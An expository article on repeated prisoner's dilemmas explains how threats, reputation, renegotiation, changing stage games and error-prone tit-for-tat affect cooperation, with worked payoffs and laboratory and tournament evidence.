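# Repeated Games: How an Early Refusal to Cooperate Affects Later Cooperation

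## How a later response can make cooperation worthwhile now

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its next choice on what the other has done so far. Two shops that watch each other's prices are in one, and so are two colleagues who cover each other's shifts. Economists, biologists and psychologists study such games to find out when parties with partly opposed interests will help each other without a contract or authority compelling them to. Much depends on what happens after a refusal. A party that expects to lose help tomorrow if it refuses help today has a reason to help today, even if it cares only about itself. But when one party does withhold help, the other may do the same, and the two can end up refusing each other for a long time.

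The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash anticipated much of the later theory in ten sentences of comments on a draft of Flood's report. He distinguished games of fixed length from games that may always continue, and he described the strategy now called grim trigger.

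### A single round

Each player either cooperates, which helps the other player but lowers its own payoff, or defects, which means refusing to help. Both choose at the same time. The table lists the player's own payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Work on repeated play usually adds the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

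If the players meet only once, defection is the best move whatever the partner does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

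In a single meeting, a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still does better by defecting, so reassurance does not help. Cooperation becomes worthwhile only if the payoffs change, and a second meeting can change them.

### Rules for playing again

After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ = 1/2 and ten when δ = 0.9. A payoff three rounds ahead counts only if the game lasts that long, so a player weights it by δ³. Someone who gets 3 in every round expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) in total. The algebra is the same for players who are sure to play forever but value later payoffs less, and economists use δ for both cases. In both cases, the players never know that a round is the last. A known end changes the reasoning, as the two-stage games in the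 next section show.

A strategy for the repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history. Two simple strategies recur throughout the literature. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat owes its fame to Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and then won a second tournament whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. But how well a strategy does depends heavily on which other strategies it meets. In a rerun two decades later that stayed close to Axelrod's design, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

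Both rules are memory-one strategies, meaning that they depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating define such a strategy, and *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) writes them as (p₀; p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). The first applies to the opening round. The other four apply after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move listed first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected. The table follows the list of well-known strategies given in this form in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020), with grim trigger added.

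| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability q. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats their last move after a high payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a low one (1 or 0).

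Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in their response to DC, where the player defected in the previous round and the partner cooperated. This happens when the partner goes back to cooperating while the player is retaliating. A player using tit-for-tat then cooperates again, which ends the retaliation, while one using grim trigger keeps defecting whatever the partner does.

### How likely the next round must be

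The table compares what different plans earn a player whose partner uses one of these two rules. Its last two columns give the expected total for two values of δ.

| Partner's rule | Player's plan | Payoffs by round | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 7.50 | 12.00 |
| Either | Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 6.50 | 8.00 |
| Grim trigger | Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 0, 0, … | 5.00 | 5.00 |
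| Tit-for-tat | Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 7.70 | 11.75 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 7.81 | 11.43 |

Against grim trigger, a player who has defected once may as well go on defecting, because a return to cooperation earns 0 in every later round. The choice is therefore between 3 forever and 5 followed by 1 forever. Cooperation is at least as good when

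R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2. Defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the player does better by defecting unless they expect at least one later round on average, which requires δ ≥ 1/2.

Sustaining cooperation takes a higher δ under tit-for-tat than under grim trigger, because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the defector does. The partner's next move depends only on the player's last one, which leaves three plans to check: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two. Always defecting yields the same payoffs as it does against grim trigger, so the condition δ ≥ 1/2 still applies. A player who alternates, starting with defection, gets T and then S in each pair of rounds, while a steady cooperator gets R twice. Cooperation is at least as good as alternating when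 R + δR ≥ T + δS, which gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. The same condition applies to a player who defects once and then cooperates for good, since that player gets T and then S once before returning to R.

When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the threat of permanent defection keeps a selfish partner cooperating, but the threat of a single retaliation does not. At δ = 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 7.81, while always cooperating earns 7.50. A more forgiving rule deters the same defection only when the expected future is longer.

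So far the derivation has assumed that the player will carry out the threat. With grim trigger this is reasonable, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and against a permanent defector it is better to defect (1 per round) than to cooperate (0). With tit-for-tat, a selfish player often would not carry out the threat. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and one of them nonetheless defects once. If the victim retaliates, the two alternate defections and the victim collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the victim cooperates anyway, both return to 3 per round. By the same arithmetic as before, retaliation is better for the victim only when δ is below 2/3, but tit-for-tat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3. So whenever the threat is strong enough to deter, a selfish victim would rather not carry it out, except when δ is exactly 2/3 and the two choices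 are equally good. Game theorists therefore say that tit-for-tat is, in general, not subgame perfect, meaning that in some situations, even if they never arise, following the rule is not the player's best move.

The five-number notation also covers players who respond with probabilities. Among such players, a harsher answer to defection can look better than it is. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A generous player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the partner's cooperation and 0.3 after the partner's defection. A suspicious player does so with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. Each round's outcome determines the chances of the next, so the long-run share of each outcome can be calculated from these four numbers. When the two meet, the generous player cooperates in 9/16 of rounds and averages 1.94 points, while the suspicious player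 cooperates in 7/16 and averages 2.57. Yet by the chapter's formula, two generous players average 2.69 each and two suspicious players only 1.69. Against either type of partner, the suspicious player would have earned more by being generous. Withholding help more often can therefore let a player outscore its partner while lowering its own score.

### Permission without a guarantee

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are only two of the rules that can sustain cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anybody had published it. Under the theorem, players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than it could secure alone. In this game a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation meets the condition. So does an uneven arrangement in which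 both cooperate for three rounds and then, in every fourth round, one player defects while the other cooperates, which pays them 3.5 and 2.25 on average. The worse-off player has reason to accept this if the alternative is mutual defection, which pays 1.

Constant defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If a partner will always defect, a player who cooperates once loses a point and changes nothing afterwards. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not certain. The theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria will occur, or how two players would settle on the same one.

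Laboratory evidence bears this out. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects who played prisoner's dilemmas of uncertain length for money. By their seventh repeated game, subjects cooperated in the opening round 14% of the time when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49% of the time when it was high enough. The threshold clearly matters. Still, about half of the opening moves above it were defections, and the rates varied a great deal from one set of payoffs to another. (Language models may be a different case: in earlier work that *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews, they cooperated at high rates that hardly responded to δ.)

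One reason for the shortfall is that players do not know which rule their partner is using, whereas the grim trigger condition assumes the partner will certainly start by cooperating. Suppose the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always. Cooperating first then risks getting 0 in the opening round, and with the payoffs above the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that this kind of uncertainty explains cooperation rates better than the equilibrium condition alone, though much of the variation remains unexplained. In their data, cooperation is high only where it is worthwhile even for a player with considerable doubts about the partner. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile if the player sees at least a 20% chance that the partner is using grim trigger.

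### Why withhold help after a refusal?

The thresholds are based on treating withheld help as a threat, which is meant to influence future behavior. But a party that stops helping after a refusal may have other reasons, and an observer can't tell the difference from the move alone.

A player that responds to a refusal by refusing in turn may want to deter the next one. This makes sense only if more rounds are likely and the partner will notice the response and connect it with its own refusal. The player may instead be protecting itself, since the refusal is evidence that the partner is unreliable, and cooperating with a defector yields 0 while defecting yields 1. Self-protection works even if the partner never learns of it, but it is unnecessary once there is good reason to think the refusal was an accident. Finally, the player may want retribution. Because retribution is for a past wrong,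 it requires neither another round nor a partner who learns anything.

The two rules above differ in this way. The threat in grim trigger is there to deter defection, but once deterrence has failed, a player keeps defecting for self-protection, since the partner will now defect too. Under tit-for-tat, when δ is above 2/3, retaliation is harder to justify on selfish grounds once the partner has defected. A player who retaliates anyway is either following the rule mechanically or wants something besides points. Players' reasons for refusing also differ across the cases in later sections, and this affects what could end the refusals.

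The motives are hard to separate in people, because defection in a prisoner's dilemma costs the defector nothing in that round. Many experiments therefore let subjects pay to reduce someone else's earnings, which is a stronger act than withholding help. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) ensured that the person who lost money would never find out about the punishment. Hidden punishment can neither deter nor protect, yet both victims and bystanders used it frequently. This is fairly direct evidence that people want payback for its own sake.

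Other results suggest that people also act with future rounds in mind. In both experiments of *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, subjects who had punished a partner's first defection had more than eleven times the odds of cooperating when that partner later trusted them, compared with subjects who had let it go. Those who punished cooperated with these partners about as often as with partners who had never defected, as we would expect if people punish to bargain for better treatment in a relationship they mean to keep. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, compared how the same person acts with and without a future round, and found that the most common motive for cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is strategic. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a broadly similar conclusion with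 a different repeated game, although past kindness also had some effect.

Punishment meant to deter defection does not always do so. In a two-round trust game that *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* describes, 44% of first-round trusters punished a partner who defected. The punished partners sent fewer points in the second round and were more likely to punish in return. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed evidence from inside and outside the laboratory and also found that punishment often provokes retaliation. They argue that many people punish to draw level with the other person or get ahead. If so, this competitive motive is distinct from deterrence, self-protection and payback. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* still describes the question of why people punish as hotly contested.

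## Two-stage games: refusing in the first stage, losing help in the second

The thresholds for δ assumed that players never know which round is the last. This section considers two selfish players who play the same prisoner's dilemma exactly twice, and both know it. Two rounds are the fewest in which refusing could lose a player later help, but in this game a first-round refusal doesn't reduce the help the refuser gets in the second.

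Nothing follows the last round, so each player does better by defecting there, whatever happened before. Both can work this out in advance, so each expects a payoff of 1 in round two regardless of what it does in round one, and may as well take the higher payoff from defecting in round one too. Both finish with 2 points each, whereas cooperating in both rounds would have given them 6 each. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It works just as well for ten rounds or a hundred, because once the last round is settled, the same argument applies to the round before it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe cooperation as unraveling from a known final round.

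Adding rounds does not help, because the players have nothing to threaten each other with. A player whose partner defects in round one can only respond by defecting in round two, which it was going to do anyway.

### A second stage with something to lose

In the next example, stage one is still the prisoner's dilemma, but stage two is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other's choice.

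| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Player chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, since a player who switches alone gets 0. Both prefer the A equilibrium, but if each expects the other to choose B, both will choose B. The players can therefore withhold the better outcome from each other.

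Suppose both players plan to cooperate in stage one, then choose A if both cooperated and B otherwise. A player who follows the plan gets 3 + 4 = 7, while one who defects in stage one gets 5 + 1 = 6. Defecting gains 2 now and loses 3 later, so a selfish player cooperates, even though both know when the game ends. The threat also passes the test that tit-for-tat failed, because after a defection each player expects the other to choose B, and the best reply to B is B.

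The margin for deterrence is not large. If a defection leads the pair to B only with probability p, the expected loss is 3p, so p must be at least 2/3 to deter defection. If the punishment is certain but stage two may not take place, the probability that it does must also be at least 2/3.

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna generalized this idea in 1985. If the stage game has several equilibria and some give lower payoffs than others, players in a long enough finite game can sustain cooperation in the early rounds by threatening to switch to a worse equilibrium after a defection. Later work, up to *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020), has settled exactly which payoffs players can sustain as the number of rounds grows. As in endless games, cooperation is only one possible outcome. In the two-stage game, players who expect A whatever happens in stage one will both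 defect in that stage and get 1 + 4 = 5 each.

### The renegotiation objection

If the victim follows the plan and plays B after a defection, both players lose 3 points, and the victim doesn't recover the points lost in stage one. Both would gain by agreeing to forget the defection and play A, and if they can talk, it is hard to see why they wouldn't. A player who foresees this agreement in stage one therefore has no reason to fear B, and will defect. On this argument, being able to make up afterwards leaves both players worse off, with 5 points each instead of 7.

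The objection applies only when the punishment hurts the victim too. Suppose stage two had another equilibrium that gave the defector 1 and the victim 5. It would deter defection just as well, and the victim would not want to forget the defection. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, make this point about price-fixing, then test the objection in a game where it should be strongest, because both players rank the stage-two equilibria in the same order.

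The 346 subjects, students at an American university, played in pairs. Each chose a Low, Medium or High price, shown on screen only as a letter. In stage one, two High prices earned 60 each. A player who undercut a High price with Medium earned 114 and left the partner with −24. Played alone, this stage had one equilibrium, in which both chose Low and earned 15 each. In stage two, two High prices earned 120 each, two Medium 90 and two Low 30, and all three pairs were equilibria. Undercutting in stage one therefore gained a player 54. Moving from High to Medium in stage two lost that player only 30, too little to deter undercutting, while moving to Low lost 90. To deter it, Low has to follow undercutting at least 60% of the time (54/90).

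Each subject played 20 of these two-stage games, with a new partner every time. The first ten allowed no communication, and by the tenth, 86% of subjects chose Low in stage one and only 4% chose High. From the eleventh game on, the rules about messages differed between groups. The middle columns of the table show what share of the subjects who had agreed on High and kept to it chose High again in stage two.

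| Messages allowed | High again if the partner kept the agreement | High again if the partner broke it | High prices in stage one, games 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Kept disappearing |
| A form: proposed prices for stage one | 90% | 9% | Jumped, then almost vanished |
| A form: the same, plus a plan for stage two | 99% | 33% | Jumped, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before stage one | 97% | 45% | Jumped, dipped, recovered to 72% |
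| Free chat before each stage | 100% | 65% | Jumped and stayed high |

Players in the third group could write down exactly the plan that the theory calls for, but cooperation still collapsed because most of their threats were too weak. Nine in ten of the explicit threats on the form named Medium as the punishment, and a player who undercuts and then suffers Medium gets 114 + 90 = 204, against 180 for cooperating throughout. In free chat, every explicit threat named Low. Receiving one reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points, whereas receiving a promise or an appeal to mutual benefit had no measurable effect. People can find the right threat, but they seem to need conversation and some experience to do so. Explicit threats were rare in the first games with chat and became common only later, when cooperation recovered.

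The last row of the table supports half of the objection. After a betrayal, at least one player proposed High for stage two in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs then achieved it. Punishment became so weak that cheating gained a player 35 points on average in games 15 and 16, yet this group cooperated more than any other.

Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat let victims tell cheaters off. Of the subjects whose partner had cheated them, 73% did so, often crudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A reprimand costs nothing, and the victim can still play High after delivering it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 56 subjects who never received a reprimand broke only 2% of their agreements, and Cooper and Kühn suggest that they were afraid of one. But people who rarely cheat give others little reason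 to reprimand them, so the figure would be much the same if these subjects simply liked to keep their word. The other 20 broke 49% of their agreements, and 52% once somebody had reprimanded them, so the reprimands did not reform the people who received them.

Games in which players can renegotiate but cannot scold offer better support for the renegotiation argument. When Cooper and Kühn let players see the stage-one result and then send a form with their intended stage-two price, cooperation neither rose nor fell. Andersson and Wengström's *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2012) found that messages sent before play raised cooperation, but much less when players could also send messages between the stages, as the argument predicts. Later talk seems to weaken an earlier threat when players can use it only to arrange a return to cooperation, and to weaken it less when the victim can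 also express anger.

### Does the threat have to be credible?

In theory, a threat deters only if carrying it out would be an equilibrium. Two experiments tested this by adding a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, and their results conflict.

Angelova, Bruttel and colleagues (2013), in *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?*, added an equilibrium to a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which made it possible for selfish players to cooperate in every round but the last. The equilibrium was strict in one version, so a player who deviated alone would do worse, and weak in the other, so a player could deviate alone without losing anything. In both short and long games, the strict equilibrium raised cooperation above the level in the ordinary game, but the weak one did not. This suggests that people respond to how firmly players would stick to the punishment.

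Bayer (2019), in *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games*, found no such sensitivity. His 118 subjects played games of six rounds, in which mutual cooperation paid 5 each and mutual defection 2. Two of his three groups could also punish, which left the punisher with −1 and a partner who did not punish with −4. The two groups differed only in what happened when both players punished at once. In one, each got −1, so punishing was the best reply to punishment and the threat was credible. In the other, each got −5, so punishing back made things worse and selfish players should never have punished at all. Out of twelve possible cooperative moves per pair, subjects made 5.5 on average with the credible threat, 5.8 with the other and 4.2 with no punishment. (The first of these was only marginally different from the last in statistical terms.)

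Bayer's subjects punished most in the final round, when they could no longer teach their partner anything. Punishments made up about 24% of final-round choices where the threat was credible and 17% where it was not. The most likely motive is revenge, and a player who wants revenge makes the threat believable whether or not punishing is an equilibrium. This may be why Bayer's result differs from the earlier one. His third action let players hurt a partner at little loss to themselves, and angry people will do that without working out the equilibria.

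Punishment also lowered earnings. Punished players often punished back, and pairs earned about 34 points per game when they could punish, compared with 39 when they could not. About 30% of the games with punishment ended below 24 points, which is what a pair would have earned by defecting in every round. Still, punishment was more effective than simply withdrawing help at restoring cooperation, since players were more likely to cooperate just after their partner had punished than just after their partner had defected.

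### Not knowing what the partner is like

Bayer's third group played the ordinary prisoner's dilemma for six rounds and knew it would end there. In the first round 59% cooperated, and the share fell to 11% in the last, although by backward induction none of them should have cooperated in any round.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an explanation in 1982. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and will reason the same way. A little doubt about this can change how they play throughout the game.

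Ann and Ben play three rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ann is selfish, and everybody knows it. Ben is either selfish or a committed grim trigger player, and Ann thinks the two equally likely. In round three Ann will defect, and so will Ben if he is selfish. If both cooperated in round one, Ann will cooperate again in round two. Cooperating gets her 3 and then 5 if Ben is committed, or 0 and then 1 if he is selfish, for an expected total of 4.5. Defecting gets her 5 and then 1, or 1 and then 1, for an expected total of 4.

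This gives a selfish Ben a reason to cooperate at first. If he cooperates in round one, Ann still thinks he may be committed and cooperates in round two, when he defects. He gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If he defects in round one, she knows he is selfish and never cooperates again, so he gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Ann expects 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 from cooperating in round one and 7 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate in round one, even though Ann is selfish and Ben may well be too.

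In longer games, a much smaller doubt is enough. Kreps and his co-authors showed that if there is even a slight chance that one player follows tit-for-tat, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

Here, if Ben defects early, he loses Ann's later help because he has revealed that he is selfish. She stops cooperating to protect herself, not to punish him. The renegotiation objection therefore doesn't apply, because a proposal to forget the matter would not change what she has learned. The drawback is that a selfish player's good record is partly pretense, which he drops when too little of the game remains to make it worthwhile.

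High cooperation that falls toward the end, as in Bayer's data, fits this account well. Reuben and Suetens add some support. They deliberately chose a game in which cooperation could not be part of an equilibrium under the standard assumptions about selfish players, yet strategic cooperation was still the most common kind. A wish to look cooperative can explain this, but ordinary threats cannot. Reputation does not explain the 11% who cooperated in Bayer's last round, when looking cooperative could no longer benefit them.

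### When the first move changes the second game

The effects described so far are on what the players do in the next stage or what they believe. An early defection can also change the game itself.

One way an early refusal can affect later cooperation is through the players' own attitudes. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) models people who find defection less and less attractive as they cooperate with each other. Late in the game they no longer want to defect, so the backward-induction argument for defecting in every round fails. Players can then cooperate in the early rounds too, because anyone who defects early stands to lose the others' cooperation.

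The change can also be physical. Suppose two herders share a pasture and both will overgraze it in the second year, since no third year follows. If both held back in the first year, the pasture is still in good condition and overgrazing it yields 4 each. If either overgrazed in the first year, it yields only 1 each. With first-year payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma, a first-year defection gains 2 and then loses 3, as in the coordination game. But here the loss doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat, so it happens even if the herders forgive each other or the first-year defection was an accident.

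A game of this form is a stochastic game, in which the players' moves influence which game they play next, sometimes with an element of chance. Christian Hilbe and co-authors studied such games in 2018, using simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In their leading example, a pair plays a more valuable game as long as both cooperate and moves to a less valuable one after a defection. Cooperation could become common even when neither game, repeated on its own, would have supported much of it.

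However, the effect of refusing depends on how the first stage feeds into the second. Szolnoki and Chen (2021), in *Tactical cooperation of defectors in a multi-stage public goods game*, modeled a public goods game, in which group members may pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally. In their version, the group adds the first pot to a second one, which is multiplied again before anyone receives a share. Nobody is excluded, so someone who refuses in the first stage still gets a full share at the end. Players were arranged on a grid and imitated successful neighbors. Contributing in the first stage and free-riding in the second did best over much of the parameter range. Players who contributed in both stages took over only when the second multiplier was high.

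Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games*, increased the penalty for refusing by letting only first-stage contributors into the second stage. Groups have ten members, and a contribution costs 1. The first-stage pot is multiplied by r₁ and shared equally among all members, so contributing loses 1 − r₁/10. A single contributor in a population of refusers enters the second stage alone, contributes 1 and gets back r₂, the second-stage multiplier, for a profit of r₂ − 1. Contributing starts to spread once this profit exceeds the first-stage loss, which happens when r₂ > 2 − r₁/10. With r₁ = 1.8 the threshold is 1.82, far below the 10 needed to break even on one's own contribution in a full group.

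Exclusion gets cooperation started, but it does not prevent free-riding in the second stage. As contributors multiply, players can do better by contributing in the first stage to get in and then free-riding in the second. Free-riders spread, the second stage loses its value, and people stop contributing to get in. The few who still do are then nearly alone in the second stage and do well again. For middling values of r₂, such as 3.8, the simulated population repeats this cycle indefinitely. When r₂ is 8.8 or above, it settles into a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders.

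Salahshour also tried letting the first-stage refusers play a second stage among themselves. This could help cooperation, even though it might seem to remove the incentive to contribute. Over the generations, the players who contributed in the first stage were increasingly the same ones who contributed in the second, so contributors mostly shared their pot with one another.

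## Tit-for-tat when moves can go wrong

Nearly every defection discussed so far has been deliberate. Real interactions also contain noise, meaning errors that reverse a player's intended move or make it appear reversed. Someone may mean to help but forget, or may help without the other party finding out. In both cases the other party sees a refusal and has to respond without knowing whether it was intended. Tit-for-tat is a good rule to test with noise because its reputation comes from tournaments between computer programs in which no such errors occurred.

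### How tit-for-tat won

Axelrod's first tournament had fourteen entries from researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest total won. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest entry. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each side earns from steady mutual cooperation and the 200 each earns from steady mutual defection.

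Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit-for-tat did not outscore a single opponent. It never can, because it defects only after its partner has, so the best it can do is tie. It earned its points in matches where both sides scored well. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places because they earned about 600 points with one another. The order among those eight depended largely on two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 with each kingmaker, while none of the other seven scored more than 433 with one of them.

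Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to the fact that it never starts a conflict, retaliates at once, and returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. The rule is also simple enough for a partner to work out. But the format of the contest helped too. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to replay it in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the contests, while an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

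The second tournament had 63 programs, including the random one, and the entrants did not know how long the matches would be. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but not certain. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the first tournament's result, which led many entrants to write programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it.

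### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Ben both use tit-for-tat. They cooperate until round 4, when Ben means to cooperate but defects.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Ben's move | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Ann's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 5 Ann copies Ben's defection while Ben copies Ann's cooperation. In round 6 Ben copies the defection that his own mistake provoked, while Ann copies his cooperation. They keep alternating this way because nothing in the rule stops it, and each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

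Only another mistake can end the alternation. In round 7, for example, Ann is due to defect and Ben to cooperate. If Ann cooperates by mistake, both players keep cooperating afterwards, but if Ben defects by mistake, both keep defecting. The two mistakes are equally likely, so the next one is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Once both are defecting, a mistaken cooperation by either player only brings back the alternation.

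If each move goes wrong with a small probability e, a cooperating pair starts alternating with a probability of about 2e per round, since either player can slip. An alternating pair returns to cooperation with probability e and falls into mutual defection with probability e. A pair in mutual defection goes back to alternating with probability 2e. In the long run, these changes balance, and the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then cooperates in half of all rounds and averages (3 + 2 × 2.5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if each player tossed a coin in every round.

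The answer does not depend on the error rate, as the exact formula in *Direct Reciprocity* confirms. If each player cooperates with probability p after the other cooperates and q after the other defects, each cooperates in a share q/(1 − p + q) of rounds. Tit-for-tat with error rate e has p = 1 − e and q = e, so the share is e/(2e) = 1/2 for any e above zero.

Cooperation does last longer when errors are rarer. If 1% of moves go wrong, it lasts an average of 50 rounds, and the pair then needs an average of 150 rounds to get back to it. Errors therefore matter little to two players who expect to meet ten times. In the 1,000-round games simulated in *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (2024), the average score of tit-for-tat players moved toward 2.25 as the error rate approached one in a thousand, or about one error per game.

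There was a hint of this problem in the first tournament. One entry, Joss, played tit-for-tat except that it answered about one cooperative move in ten with a defection. A partner can't distinguish these defections from accidents. In Rapoport and colleagues' table, Joss averaged 230 points per match against tit-for-tat, which averaged 225. Both scores are barely above the 200 points each would get from constant mutual defection.

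Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with 1% of moves reversed. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which is mostly tit-for-tat but has steps for escaping alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say the test is not quite fair, because many entrants would have added such steps if they had expected errors.

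### Letting some defections pass

The simplest fix is to retaliate less often, as in generous tit-for-tat. In round 5, Ann now forgives Ben's mistake with probability q, and if she does, both cooperate again immediately. If she retaliates, Ben forgives her with the same probability in round 6. With q = 1/3, the pair returns to mutual cooperation an average of three rounds after the mistake.

Generosity has to stop somewhere, because a partner who expects forgiveness may defect on purpose. In a very long game, two kinds of exploitation set the limit. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 immediately. With probability 1 − q the player retaliates, which costs the partner R − S = 3. The defection does not pay if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than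 steady cooperation as long as q is at most 1/2. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

If the game may end after each round, retaliation may never come, so the limit is lower. The first condition becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which allows a forgiveness rate of 0.26 when δ = 0.9 and none when δ = 2/3, the point at which plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection. The limit also depends on the payoffs. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, study a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Their equilibrium conditions, applied to generous tit-for-tat, reduce to q ≤ 1 − c/b, so players can forgive more often when the benefit of help is large relative to what the helper gives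 up.

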